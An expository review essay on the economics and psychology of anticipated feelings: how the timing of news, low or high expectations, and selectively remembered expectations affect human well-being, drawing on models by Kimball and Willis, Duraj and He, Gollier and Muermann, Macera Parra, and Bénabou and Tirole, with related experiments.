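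With diminishing sensitivity only, gradual good news leaves the person 20.3 better off on average. A winner feels elation of 50 twice, instead of 70.7 once from the announcement alone. Most losers get their bad news all at once, and the few who don't will have felt some hope first. All the beliefs are correct, since three quarters of the people who hear nothing from the friend have won. An agent that values elation can therefore raise its lifetime utility just by changing when its news arrives, without deceiving itself.

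When losses also count double, the same arrangement makes hearing the result half as unpleasant. But if losses still count double and there is no diminishing sensitivity, the arrangement is worse than hearing everything at once. An agent would have to know how its feelings respond to gains and losses to choose the better arrangement.

Duraj and He prove the general versions. Given diminishing sensitivity, getting bad news gradually and good news in one piece is always worse than hearing everything at once, with or without loss aversion. Getting good news gradually and bad news in one piece is better than hearing everything at once if loss aversion is weak enough. So the person in the last section, whose friend passed on wins and withheld losses, would have done better with a friend who passed on losses and withheld wins.

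People can arrange when and how they receive their own news. *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News*, an earlier version of Duraj and He's paper, gives two examples. Ann is waiting to hear about a job. An offer could come on any day of the week, but a rejection would come only on Friday, so each day without an offer is a little bad news. She sets an email filter to hold all the firm's messages until Friday evening. Bob's relative is in quarantine and will fall ill within the week if she has the virus. He usually phones her once a week but switches to every day, because each time he hears that she is well, he gets a little good news.

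The earlier version also calculates the best schedule over five periods when losses count one and a half times as much as gains and feelings grow with the square root of the change in expectation. If the person has won, their expectation should rise from 50 to 55.6, 62.6, 71.5, 83.4 and finally 100. If they have lost, it should follow the same path until a random period, when all the bad news arrives at once. Equal steps would give a winner more elation, but a rational person's expectation wouldn't rise that way in response to the messages. If the friend always revealed a loss in the first period, for example, silence would prove that the person had won, and all the good news would come at once.

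### Why a kind friend may not be believed

These schedules work only if someone fixes the rule in advance, as Ann does with her filter. Suppose instead that a friend decides what to say after learning the result, and that the person has lost and feels gains and losses equally, with diminishing sensitivity. Telling them now produces a feeling of −70.7. If the friend first hints at a win and the person believes it, their expectation rises to 75 (+50) and later falls to zero (−86.6), for a total of −36.6, so misleading them is kinder. But the person knows the friend has this reason to mislead them, and therefore ignores the hint.

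Duraj and He show that in this case the person ends up feeling no better than if the friend had said nothing, however many periods the friend has, even though both want the same thing. Strong loss aversion can make some hints work again, because it makes the disappointment after false hope more painful. If feelings grow with the square root of the size of the news, good and bad outcomes are equally likely, and the friend can speak only once before the announcement, this happens once losses count about 2.41 times as much as gains. A person who dreads bad news more can therefore end up better off than one who dreads it less, because their friend has less reason to raise false hopes.

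### Suspense and surprise

So far the agent has cared about whether news is good or bad, but an agent such as a football fan may also enjoy not knowing. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) defines suspense as the variance of the next period's beliefs, and surprise as the distance between the present belief and the previous one. Suspense is high just before the prize draw because the person's belief is about to jump to certainty one way or the other. If a friend leaks the result early, the person loses that suspense.

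An audience that wants suspense or surprise should dislike hearing everything at once, the opposite of what Kőszegi and Rabin predict. Marginal Revolution's *An economic model of the mystery novel, and are sports suspense-optimal?* (2015) quotes Ely and colleagues' description of a mystery novel that reveals information gradually. The reader always leans towards thinking the accused guilty or innocent, any chapter may reverse this, and the reversals become rarer but more dramatic as the book goes on.

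Some evidence suggests that people respond to news in this way. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) tested the definition of suspense with a task based on blackjack, and the players' responses supported it. In *Unscripted drama*, Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019) modelled television audiences for English Premier League football, using nearly 50,000 minute-by-minute observations. They found that suspense, surprise and a third quantity, which they call shock, each helped explain how many people were watching. Shock is the difference between the current chances of each result and the chances before kick-off.

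Game shows help distinguish the two theories. In the earlier version of their paper, Duraj and He compare two shows with five rounds each. In the first, the rounds are easy, with an 87% chance of winning each, and the contestant must win all five. In the second, the rounds are hard, with a 13% chance of winning each, and the contestant needs to win only one. Both shows give the contestant a one-half chance of the prize and have the same amount of suspense and surprise. But viewers who support the contestant get gradual good news from the first show and gradual bad news from the second. Duraj and He say that most real shows are like the first, though they give no count to support this.

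### What people choose

Kőszegi and Rabin's best evidence is indirect. They cite an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters in which people had $2 in each round and could bet any part of it. On average, two bets in three lost, and the third won two and a half times the amount staked. One group decided and saw the result every round. The other decided for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result. The first group bet much less, as expected if every separate loss hurts. Charles Bellemare and colleagues later showed people the result of every round but let them change their bets only every three rounds, and found that how often people saw results explained most of the difference. Michael Haigh and John List found a larger effect among professional traders than among students.

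Experiments that ask people directly how they want to learn about a prize give conflicting results. In Duraj and He's review, two studies find that people prefer to hear everything at once, and four find that they prefer to hear it gradually. Duraj and He think diminishing sensitivity could explain this, because it makes hearing everything at once neither the best option nor the worst, so people's choice depends on which alternative they are offered. This explanation is fair, but the mixed results give the theory little support because it is compatible with either preference.

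An experiment by Faruk Gul, Paulo Natenzon, Erkut Ozbay and Wolfgang Pesendorfer tests the idea better, because it varies how the gradual option delivers news. 59% of people chose the gradual option over hearing everything early when it delivered good news in pieces and bad news all at once, but only 40% did when it delivered bad news in pieces. The difference is in the direction that Duraj and He predict. But two experiments reached opposite conclusions about whether people prefer many small pieces of good news with a risk of one large piece of bad news, or the reverse.

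Outside the laboratory, some people avoid news altogether. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, a hereditary disorder that reduces healthy life expectancy to about 50 years. A cheap and quick genetic test predicts the disease perfectly. Yet Oster and colleagues report that fewer than 10% of people at risk take it before they have symptoms, although those at higher risk are more likely to take it.

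Kőszegi and Rabin's agent would take the test, because it would have to learn the truth eventually and in their model no schedule is better than learning everything now, even ignoring the practical value of knowing. Diminishing sensitivity gives a more plausible reason to refuse. For an untested person, each healthy year is a little good news and the first symptoms would be one large piece of bad news, so waiting resembles the third row of the table. Someone might also refuse in the hope of dying of something else first and never getting the bad news.

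These explanations assume that untested people judge their risk accurately, which doesn't seem to be true. Oster and colleagues found that untested people were optimistic about their chances and made decisions about children, saving and work as if they did not have the disease. People with a confirmed diagnosis behaved quite differently. Oster and colleagues conclude that people are choosing comfortable beliefs as well as avoiding a test, and that a model with accurate beliefs cannot account for the data. On their account, refusing the test matters largely because it lets people keep believing they are healthy. They published a correction to the article in 2016.

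## Does it pay to expect less?

Many of the untested people at risk of Huntington's disease kept their expectations high. People often advise each other to do the opposite and expect little, so that they can only be pleasantly surprised. Someone who follows this advice sincerely expects less, remembers everything correctly, and compares the result with the expectation they really held.

### Dismay now, surprise later

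Suppose the person in the prize draw, who has an even chance of winning 100 units, talks themselves into expecting 30 instead of 50. A win will then bring news of +70 instead of +50, and a loss will bring −30 instead of −50. The news from the result averages +20 instead of zero. But the person's estimate of their own future has just fallen by 20, which is bad news today. Kimball and Willis conclude that it may be harder to gain from low expectations than people think, because the pleasant surprise later is matched by equal dismay now.

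The dismay comes first, so an impatient person might seem to lose by the exchange. They don't, because discounting shrinks both sides equally. If the person lowers their expectation of next period's lifetime utility by $d$, today's estimate falls by only $\beta d$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor. The surprise next period is $d$, which is worth $\beta d$ today:

$$-\beta d + \beta \times d = 0.$$

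If $\beta$ is 0.9 and the draw is one period away, cutting the expectation by 20 brings news of −18 today and +20 on average next period. Discounted to today, that +20 is worth 18, so the two cancel. If elation takes several periods to fade, both numbers grow by the same factor and still cancel.

Someone who was gloomy from the start also gives up some good news. A person who learns that they are in the draw and judges the odds correctly gets news of +50, while a person who expects only 30 gets +30. The gloomy person gets 20 fewer units of good news at the beginning and, on average, 20 more at the end.

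The balance depends on feelings being proportional to news. If losses count double, cutting the expectation from 50 to 30 makes the person feel 40 worse today. The average feeling from the result improves by only 30, from −25 to +5, so the person is 10 worse off overall. Raising the expectation to 70 makes them feel 20 better today but 30 worse on average later, which is also a net loss of 10. A loss-averse person therefore does best to leave their expectation alone. This changes if they feel news about a distant prize less strongly, as Kőszegi and Rabin suppose people may. Once today's news has less than three quarters of its full strength, lowering the expectation makes them feel less than 30 worse today, so they are better off overall.

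### When there is no time left to recover

Kimball and Willis make one exception to the balance, for people close to death. Suppose again that each unit of news produces 1 unit of elation in the period when it arrives and 0.5 in the next, with no discounting. A person will learn the result of the draw in the last period of their life. If they cut their expectation by 20 one period earlier, they feel −20 at once and −10 in the last period, a total of −30. The result is then better news, which brings +20, but they don't live to feel the other +10, so they end up 10 worse off. If they instead raise their expectation by 20, they gain 30 and lose only 20.

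Near the end of life, then, lowering one's expectations does harm and raising them helps. If the result will arrive only after death, as with hopes for one's grandchildren, the person never feels the disappointment. The exception is probably narrow, though. It applies only when death will come before elation fades, and in the survey after Hurricane Katrina most of the drop in happiness had disappeared within two weeks.

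### Savouring against disappointment

In Kimball and Willis's model, a person feels dismay when their expectations fall and then gets over it. But someone who expects to fail an exam may feel miserable for the whole month before it. If so, pessimism causes more misery the longer they have to wait.

In *Optimal choice and beliefs with ex ante savoring and ex post disappointment*, Gollier and Muermann (2009) built a model around this drawback. One of them runs marathons and trains for three months beforehand. If he is optimistic, he can savour the prospect of success for those three months, but he risks disappointment on the day. David Bell's earlier theory included only the disappointment, so, as Gollier and Muermann point out, everyone in it would want the lowest possible expectations.

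The person in their model chooses a lottery and then chooses what to believe about it. Their welfare is

$$V = \max_y \left[\,k\,U(y,y) + \sum_i p_i\,U(c_i, y)\right].$$

Here $c_i$ are the possible payoffs and $p_i$ their true probabilities. The anticipated payoff $y$ is the certain amount that the person would find just as good as the lottery, given the beliefs they have chosen. $U(c,y)$ is the utility of getting $c$ after anticipating $y$, and it falls as $y$ rises. The first term is the pleasure of looking forward to the result, and the weight $k$ is larger for people who savour more and for longer waits. The second term is what the person will feel, on average, when the result comes.

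If $U$ were a straight line, the person would choose either the highest possible expectation or the lowest, except at one value of $k$ where the two terms cancelled and expectations made no difference, much as in Kimball and Willis's argument. With a curved $U$ the person can settle in between. For the prize draw, take $U = z - z^2/200$ with $z = c - y/2$, so that each unit of anticipation takes away as much as half a unit of prize. This is a case of the quadratic form that Gollier and Muermann solve. The person then chooses to believe the following:

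| Weight on savouring, $k$ | Chance of winning the person believes in (true chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0% |
| 0.6 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 67% |
| 1.4 | 86% |
| 2.0 or more | 100% |

A person does better with low expectations when the wait is short or they savour little, and with high expectations otherwise. Gollier and Muermann prove that a larger $k$ never lowers the best anticipated payoff, and that choosing one's beliefs can never make up for a worse lottery.

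The model makes this kind of self-deception unusually easy. The person enjoys the false odds while using the true ones to work out how disappointed they are likely to be, which Gollier and Muermann describe as managing "some cognitive dissonance." The person also forms the false beliefs after choosing the lottery, so they cannot spoil that choice.

### How hope should change during the wait

A person who can choose their beliefs once could presumably choose them again as the result approaches. Macera Parra (2010), in *Essays on Reference-Dependent Preferences*, worked out how they should choose them over time, and later published the work as *Dynamic beliefs* (Macera, 2014). Her model combines the lasting pleasure of hope, from Gollier and Muermann, with the feeling that comes from a change in hope, as in Kimball and Willis.

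In each period of the wait, the person picks a belief $p_t$ about their chance of getting a prize worth $u$. No evidence arrives in the meantime. Their feelings in that period are

$$a_t\,p_t u + b_t\,\mu\big((p_t - p_{t-1})u\big),$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are weights and $\mu$ is a function that is steeper for losses than for gains. In Macera Parra's example, a worker thought yesterday that her chance of a bonus was 0.5 and thinks today that it is 0.8. She enjoys the 0.8, and she also enjoys the rise of 0.3. When the result arrives, she compares it with the last belief she held.

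Unless the best belief is complete confidence or complete despair, it satisfies

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T} a_s + b_t\,\mu'\big((p_t - p_{t-1})u\big) = C,$$

where $T$ is the last period before the result. The first term is the pleasure of extra hope in this period and every later one, since someone who raises their hopes today will want to keep them up and avoid the pain of a fall. The second is the value today of having hopes a little higher compared with yesterday's. $C$ is the extra disappointment that each unit of hope will cause on average when the result comes.

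Suppose that $a$ is 0.1, $b$ is 1 and $C$ is 1.5, and that $\mu'$ is 1 when hope does not change. With four periods to go, keeping the same belief is worth 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 per unit, slightly less than 1.5, so the person lowers their hopes a little. With one period to go, it is worth only 1.1, so they lower their hopes by more. The pain of disappointment is the same, but there is less time left to enjoy hoping. Macera Parra proves that hope falls throughout the wait if the prize matters enough or the person is loss averse enough.

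This result depends on each feeling in the model. If changes in hope caused no feelings, the person would be certain of success until the last period and then become certain of failure. If hope itself brought no pleasure, a gradual decline would never be the best plan, because the person could avoid repeated painful falls by starting low. If the person will never compare the outcome with what they hoped for, their hopes either stay as high as possible or rise. Macera Parra gives the example of bequests, which resembles Kimball and Willis's exception for people near death.

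Models of this kind are hard to test. Salonia (2025) argues in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences* that, under existing theories in which people care about their own beliefs, an observer cannot work out separately what a person wants and what they believe. In the table above, for example, a person who believes in any chance of winning from 0% to 100% could be choosing well, given a suitable $k$. Salonia suggests offering people information and the option to decide in advance how they will respond to each possible message. Someone who wants the information but also commits to their responses in advance presumably expects to distort it.

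Still, the two models do make testable predictions about time. Both imply that people should become less hopeful as an important result approaches.

### Do people lower their forecasts?

People often lower their expectations as news approaches. Macera Parra describes an experiment by James Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez (1996), in which 144 students estimated their exam score a month before the exam, and then five days, 50 minutes and three seconds before they learned their grades. The students started out too optimistic, became steadily less so, and were too pessimistic at the end. They gave the last two estimates during the same lecture, and in between the teacher covered material unrelated to the exam, so they had learned nothing new about their scores. In a study with a similar design by Thomas Gilovich, Margaret Kerr and Victoria Medvec, 69% of students lowered their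 predictions, 15% kept them the same, and the rest raised them.

Kimball and Willis cite two comparisons between groups. Mordecai Nisan (1972) found that people about to take a test were less confident than people who would take it in four weeks. Shepperd and colleagues found that final-year college students gave lower estimates of their first salary than students one or two years behind them. The salary result is weaker evidence of self-protection, because final-year students may know more about the job market. *Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories*, a survey of Californians before a vote on legalising cannabis, has the same weakness. As the vote approached, well-informed voters tended to become less confident that the measure would pass, but this may only reflect what they learned from following the campaign.

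Kate Sweeny and Zlatan Krizan reviewed this literature in 2013. *The Sobering Up Effect*, a summary of their review for general readers, lists examples from medical tests, exams and driving tests.

The stakes matter too, as Macera Parra's model predicts. She describes an experiment by Wilco van Dijk, Marcel Zeelenberg and Joop van der Pligt in which psychology students took a test that supposedly predicted success as either a psychologist or a lawyer. The students lowered their estimates just before hearing the result only if the test was for psychologists. Low stakes might also explain why *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations* found no decline over waits of about 12 seconds in a series of gambles.

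Another of Macera Parra's predictions fits the evidence less well. In her model, under certain conditions, a person with a shorter wait is more hopeful than someone with a longer wait at the same point in time. But in an experiment by Kevin Taylor and Shepperd, which she cites as evidence that hope declines, people who thought they might have a serious medical condition were most pessimistic when they learned that their results would come in a few moments instead of several weeks. The comparison isn't exact, because these people had expected a long wait. Even so, the result fits Gollier and Muermann's model better, since a short wait leaves little time for savouring.

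None of this proves that people lower their forecasts to feel better later. An exam result that is seconds away is frightening, and fear alone could make failure seem more likely.

### Do low expectations soften the blow?

If Kimball and Willis are right, low expectations should make people feel worse before the result and better after it. Two studies of this, published a year apart, each found only one of these effects.

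*Anticipating One's Troubles* (Golub, Gilbert and Wilson, 2009) reports two laboratory experiments and a field study in which people felt worse while expecting a bad event than while expecting a good one. Once the event had happened, their earlier expectations had no measurable effect on how they felt. On these results, pessimism makes people feel worse overall.

*The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010) compared students' predictions of their exam scores with their feelings before and after they learned the scores. After controlling for actual scores, it found no link between optimism and how students felt immediately before the news, but those who had predicted higher scores felt worse afterwards. These results suggest that expecting a lower score helps students feel better after the news without making them feel worse just before it.

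The timing of the questions may explain part of the conflict. Kimball and Willis suppose that lowering an expectation causes dismay, which then fades. If so, a researcher who asks students how they feel just before the result could miss the dismay, because many of them will have lowered their hopes earlier. That would not explain why Golub and colleagues found no benefit afterwards. Gollier and Muermann cite one more study that supports low expectations. In it, Peter McGraw, Barbara Mellers and Ilana Ritov (2004) found that recreational basketball players who were overconfident about their shots got less pleasure from the outcomes on average.

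The gambling experiments also seem to favour pessimists, since a high expectation took away more happiness when the result came than it had added beforehand. But the experiments didn't test self-deception, because the players based their expectations on odds they could see. The waits were also too short for much savouring or dread.

Other work suggests that any relief is brief. *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* studied people awaiting important real results and found that expecting the worst softened the first emotional impact of a disappointment, but only temporarily. It also made people worse at learning from the disappointment, so they remained more uncertain about later results. *Ready for the Worst?* surveyed 101 first-year students ten times a day for nine days around the release of their exam grades, and once more five months later. Students who felt worse in advance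 reacted more strongly to their grades and still felt worse at the follow-up. This is only a correlation, and a generally anxious student would probably feel worse at all three times. The finding also concerns dread, and a student can dread a result without predicting a low grade.

A low expectation can soften a disappointment only if the person compares the result with that expectation. Cho and Cho (2018), in *On Averting Negative Emotion*, tested whether people do. They asked 139 business students to choose a return on an imaginary share portfolio, from 0% to 20%, that would satisfy them. The students then picked shares, and the experimenters told all of them that their portfolio had earned almost exactly the return they had chosen. Among the 124 students in the main analysis, those with low targets rated their disappointment at 5.42 out of 9, compared with 3.14 for those with high targets.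 If the students had compared the return only with their targets, the two groups should have been equally disappointed, since everyone had met their target.

When the experimenters reminded students of their target along with the result, the ratings fell to 3.04 and 2.18, and the gap between them was no longer statistically significant. Cho and Cho conclude that students who got no reminder compared their return with the better one they might have had.

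The design has a serious weakness, which Cho and Cho partly acknowledge. Students with low targets also got lower returns, so they had more reason to be disappointed whatever they compared the result with. The reminder also did not clearly help students with low targets more than those with high ones ($p = 0.13$). But it reduced disappointment overall, without changing the return or what the students had originally said would satisfy them.

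## Can an agent gain by remembering lower expectations than it held?

In Cho and Cho's study, students were less disappointed with the same return when they had just seen the target they had set. This suggests that people can change how they feel about an outcome after it happens by changing what they compare it with, so they may not need to lower their hopes in advance.

Suppose the person in the prize draw expects 50 until the result and then remembers having expected only 30. Winning feels like news of +70 and losing feels like news of −30, an average of +20. Someone who talks themselves down to 30 before the draw also averages +20 at the result, but they have already felt 20 units of dismay. The person with the false memory never thought their prospects were worse, so no earlier dismay offsets their gain. Kimball and Willis conclude that in this case "there is a real opening for beneficial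 manipulation of beliefs."

If $m_t$ is the remembered expectation, the news the person feels is

$$v_t - m_t = (v_t - E_{t-1}v_t) + (E_{t-1}v_t - m_t).$$

The first bracket is the true news, which averages zero if the person's beliefs were rational. The second is how far the remembered expectation falls below the one actually held, and it can be positive every time. Over a lifetime the intermediate expectations no longer cancel, because each one is added at its true value and subtracted at its remembered value.

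A person who values elation gains lifetime utility, as well as a better mood, from this false memory. With $\theta$ at 0.2 and elation that lasts one period, comparing the result with 30 makes a win worth 117.5 and a loss worth −7.5. The average is 55, compared with 50 for someone who remembers accurately. If losses count double, the false memory raises the average feeling about the result from −25 to +5. Lowering the expectation in advance had the same effect on that feeling but also produced a feeling of −40 beforehand.

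### Parents and gratitude

Kimball and Willis give the example of parents telling a child about its prospects. They treat the family as one agent that outlives its members, with a gap in its memory between parent and child. Suppose parents expect their child's life to be worth 50 and are delighted. If they raise the child to expect 30, the child feels no dismay at the lower number because it never knew the higher one. As its life turns out better than 30, the child enjoys some of the same good news its parents already enjoyed.

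Gratitude can have the same effect. According to Kimball and Willis, it often involves comparing yourself with people who are worse off, instead of with what you remember expecting or think you should have expected. Someone who loses the draw and thinks about a person whose life is worth 20 units less than their own might feel +20 instead of −50.

Gratitude doesn't require a false belief, because a grateful person can remember that they expected 50 without dwelling on it. Gratitude works only if feelings depend on the comparison the person is thinking about, rather than automatically on the forecast they really made. Cho and Cho's reminders are some evidence that attention matters, though being reminded of your own target is quite different from thinking of a less fortunate neighbour.

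### An agent that knows its own habits

Charles Darwin found that he forgot facts that contradicted his theories more easily than facts that supported them, so he made a rule of writing the unwelcome ones down at once. Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, quote him as an example of someone who knew his memory was selective. In their model, people can make themselves more or less likely to remember something, though this may take effort or other resources. But they know they have reasons to do this, and they allow for it when they consult their memories.

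Suppose a person enters many draws. They expect 60 in half of them and 40 in the other half, so their average expectation is 50. By the time each result arrives, they have forgotten their expectation and have only a note of whether it was high or low. They always note "low" when they expected 40, but also half the time when they expected 60.

Three quarters of the notes are then "low", and a third of those are false. Someone who knows this takes "low" to mean

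$$\tfrac23 \times 40 + \tfrac13 \times 60 = 46.7.$$

| True expectation and note | How often | Remembered by someone who trusts the note | Remembered by someone who allows for the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, noted "high" | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 60, noted "low" | 25% | 40 | 46.7 |
| 40, noted "low" | 50% | 40 | 46.7 |
| Average: 50 | | 45 | 50 |

The trusting person gains 5 units of news per draw. The self-aware person gains 13.3 when the note is false but loses 6.7 when a "low" note is true, which happens twice as often, so their average gain is zero. If losses count double and the expectations reflect the true odds, the habit does slight harm, lowering their average feeling about the results from −24 to −24.7.

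When a self-aware person really did expect little, a win should be a wonderful surprise, but they lose some of that pleasure because they suspect they had expected more. Bénabou and Tirole describe a similar loss for people who forget bad news about their own abilities and so can never be sure that they really did well. They compare such people to a child whose parents praise everything it does. By the same reasoning, a child who knows that its parents always play down its prospects will assume that those prospects are better than its parents say.

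Bénabou and Tirole's formula covers the general case. Let $q$ be the share of expectations that were truly low, and let $\lambda$ be the chance that the person remembers a high expectation as high. When they remember a low one, the probability that the memory is correct is

$$r = \frac{q}{q + \pi(1-q)(1-\lambda)}.$$

The number $\pi$ measures how far the person allows for their own habit, from 0 for someone who trusts every memory to 1 for someone who corrects fully. In the example, $q$ and $\lambda$ are both one half, which gives these results:

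| Self-awareness, $\pi$ | What "low" means to the person | Average remembered expectation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 42.2 | 46.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 48 | 2 |
| 1 | 46.7 | 50 | 0 |

So the agent can gain on average only if it is at least partly unaware of what it does to its memories. This limits the possibility Kimball and Willis leave open quite severely but doesn't rule it out, since few people are likely to correct perfectly for their own distortions.

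In *Mindful Economics*, a review of research on why people believe what they want to, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) write that self-deception does not depend on naivety. A self-aware person discounts a suspiciously clean memory, but their belief stays too favourable as long as they can't reconstruct what they censored. This happens in the example, where the self-aware person expected 60 but remembers expecting 46.7. However, their other memories are wrong in the opposite direction, and the errors cancel.

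The two kinds of error needn't be equally common. Suppose the person expected 60 in 70% of draws and noted "low" in 90% of those. They now take "low" to mean 53.5. In 63% of draws they remember expecting about 6.5 less than they did, and in 30% they remember expecting about 13.5 more. If researchers surveyed such people, most would understate their earlier expectations, yet none would gain on average. To show a gain, researchers would also have to measure the errors of people who had expected little.

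### Why an agent might do it anyway

A self-aware agent may be unable to stop understating its expectations. Just after expecting 60, the person in the example knows that they will later take a "low" note to mean 46.7, and that any result will feel better compared with 46.7 than with 60. So they have a reason to write "low" every time they expect 60, instead of half the time. Once they do, the note carries no information, and they take it to mean 50. They still have a reason to write "low", because results feel better compared with 50 than with 60. They end up with no record of their expectations and no gain in average elation.

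If forgetting takes effort, they are worse off than someone with accurate notes, because they have also spent that effort. They would do better to commit in advance to keeping accurate records, as Darwin did.

The agent in Bénabou and Tirole's 2002 model has another reason to forget. It procrastinates, because it gives the future less weight when it decides than when it plans. Suppose a task has a 60% chance of bringing a benefit of 100. When planning, the agent thinks the task is worth doing if the effort is less than 60. But if it gives the future only 70% of its earlier weight when the day comes, it will do the task only if the effort is less than 42. If the agent had forgotten some past failures and thought its chance was 86%, it would make the choice it had planned. If it were more confident than that, it would take on tasks that weren't worth the effort.

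Bénabou and Tirole prove that when forgetting is free, people with a mild self-control problem remember all their bad news and people with a severe one forget all of it. When the problem is moderate, either habit can sustain itself. Someone who usually forgets failures doesn't fully trust a memory that contains none, so forgetting one more is unlikely to make them reckless, but someone who is usually honest with themselves would trust that memory completely, so forgetting a failure could make them reckless. Two people with the same willpower can therefore end up with opposite habits, and one of them may be stuck with the worse habit.

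In this model, even a fully self-aware person can gain by forgetting bad news. Their errors about their own ability average to zero, but effort does not rise in proportion to confidence, so the effects of those errors on what they achieve need not average to zero. Bénabou and Tirole find that forgetting bad news can help when tasks are very hard and willpower is weak, but does harm when tasks are moderately challenging and the self-control problem is mild. If every effort cost in a range starting from zero is equally likely, forgetting bad news always does harm.

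This gain comes from getting more done, so only an agent with a self-control problem can have it. It also requires remembering the past as better than it was. Someone who forgets their failures expects more from the next result, so a bad result will disappoint them more unless they later forget those expectations too.

### Can anyone do this on purpose?

Intentional self-deception can sound impossible. Bénabou and Tirole cite Jean-Paul Sartre's argument that a self-deceiver must know and not know the same thing at once. They also cite the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim, who define a self-deceiver as someone who holds two contradictory beliefs, is unaware of one, and has a motive for being unaware of it.

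Bénabou and Tirole avoid the contradiction by separating the two beliefs in time. A person knows the truth today and can affect what they will remember tomorrow, so they don't have to hold both beliefs at once. This works especially well for remembered expectations. Someone who plans to remember expecting 30 can fully expect 50 until the result arrives, whereas someone who lowers their hopes in advance has to believe that their chances are worse than the evidence suggests.

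People can influence what they remember by ordinary means. In Bénabou and Tirole's examples, they go over praise repeatedly, tear up a photograph of a former lover, avoid places that bring back bad memories, or drink. Someone who wanted to forget their high hopes could avoid the friends they had boasted to and keep thinking about the one evening when they had doubts.

But someone who avoids their friends in order to forget their high hopes must also forget why they did it, or they can work out that their hopes were high. Bénabou and Tirole answer that most such actions have several possible motives. You may remember drinking a lot of wine on the evening after the news but not how much you wanted wine, so you can't tell how much of the drinking was meant to help you forget. In their 2016 review, they argue that even a very weak excuse is often enough, citing experiments in which people used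 flimsy reasons to justify dishonesty or tried to ignore the harm they did to others.

This is a better answer to Sartre than it is an argument for a lasting gain. Someone who repeatedly remembers lower expectations than they held should eventually notice that they always remember having modest hopes, which is why Bénabou and Tirole think complete naivety is even less plausible than perfect correction. The remaining possibility is an agent that notices only part of the pattern.

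A more intelligent agent may not notice more. The 2016 review describes research by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which people who scored well on tests of reflection and numeracy were less prone to self-serving reasoning about neutral questions, but more prone to it about climate change and gun control. These studies concern political beliefs, not memories of what people had hoped for, so they show only that skill at reasoning does not always make people more honest with themselves.

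Experience does not necessarily correct selective memory either. In *Selective Memory Equilibrium*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) model agents that are more likely to recall some events than others. They show that if such an agent's behaviour settles into a stable pattern, that pattern depends on the selective memory. They also find a close connection between this behaviour and that of agents that learn from experience using a mistaken model of the world.

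### Do disappointed people remember expecting less?

Psychologists have studied a similar effect called hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. *Hindsight Bias*, a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, distinguishes three things that can change once people know an outcome: their memory of what they predicted, their belief about how likely the event was, and their belief about how well they can predict. Strictly speaking, only the first involves misremembering an expectation.

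A changed belief about how likely the event was can be quite rational. Suppose the person in the draw doesn't know whether the organiser gives entrants a 70% or a 30% chance of winning, and thinks the two equally likely. They expect 50. After losing, they should think that the 30% chance was the more probable one, and their best estimate of what their chance had been falls to 42%. After winning, it rises to 58%. If they compare the result with this new estimate, a win feels like +42 and a loss like −42. Both feelings are milder than before, but the average is still zero. (A person for whom losses count double does benefit, since their average feeling improves from −25 to −21.)

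An agent with proportional feelings therefore gains only from a lopsided hindsight bias. If losers lower their estimate to 42 and winners still compare their prize with 50, the average feeling is +4.

Tykocinski (2001), in *I never had a chance*, proposed that people make a disappointment easier to bear by coming to see it as almost inevitable and the better outcome as very unlikely. She called this retroactive pessimism and reported the pattern in two studies. In one, people imagined themselves in a disappointing situation, so their answers may partly reflect how they think disappointed people talk.

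Real disappointments are harder to arrange in a study, but sports fans experience them regularly. Wann, Grieve and colleagues (2008) asked supporters of two college basketball teams to rate each team's chances of victory before the teams played each other, and again afterwards. As they predicted, the most committed fans showed the most retroactive pessimism. This fits the idea that people do it to protect themselves, because those fans had the most to be upset about. However, a defeat is also real evidence that a team was weaker than its supporters thought, and committed fans may have more to correct because they start out with the most inflated ratings.

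*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2016) describes the two main ways of studying hindsight bias. In a memory design, people make a judgement before they know the answer and later try to recall that judgement. In a hypothetical design, people who already know the answer say what they would have judged without it. Only the memory design can reveal a false memory of an earlier expectation, because people in a hypothetical design never recorded one.

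A survey of failed entrepreneurs comes closer to what Kimball and Willis have in mind. Scribbr's *What Is Hindsight Bias?* reports that 77.3% of 705 founders believed before their startup failed that it would grow into a successful business. After the failure, only 58% said they had believed this. So about a quarter of the original optimists seem to have stopped saying they had expected success, or more if some of the pessimists later said they had expected it. This is a second-hand account on a website for students, so I would not put much weight on the exact numbers.

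Even if the numbers are right, they cover only founders who failed. Successful founders might remember having been surer of success than they were, which would reduce their elation and could cancel the gain across all founders. The figures also don't show whether the founders who misremembered felt any better. People who feel low may remember their past as gloomier than it was. If so, the disappointment would be causing the false memory, and it might bring no relief.

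### What people forget and what they invent

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence that people remember selectively in their own favour, though most of it concerns how they performed rather than what they had hoped for. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020), positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded. Zimmermann attributed this partly to memory, because people recalled the two kinds of feedback differently.

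Forgetting negative feedback lets a person keep high expectations now, but the manipulation also requires them to remember those expectations as low once the result is in. Retroactive pessimism might produce that memory. Neither Zimmermann nor the studies of retroactive pessimism show the same people doing both, and the first may interfere with the second, because someone who remembers only their successes will find it harder to believe that they never expected much.

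Zimmermann also found that the bias weakened when people had an incentive to hold accurate beliefs. This suggests that people can partly correct for selective memory when they have enough reason to. They would then resemble the partly self-aware agent in the table, except that their self-awareness would rise with the stakes. Such an agent might misremember its hopes for a raffle but recall its hopes for a business quite accurately, at least if it were rewarded for accuracy.

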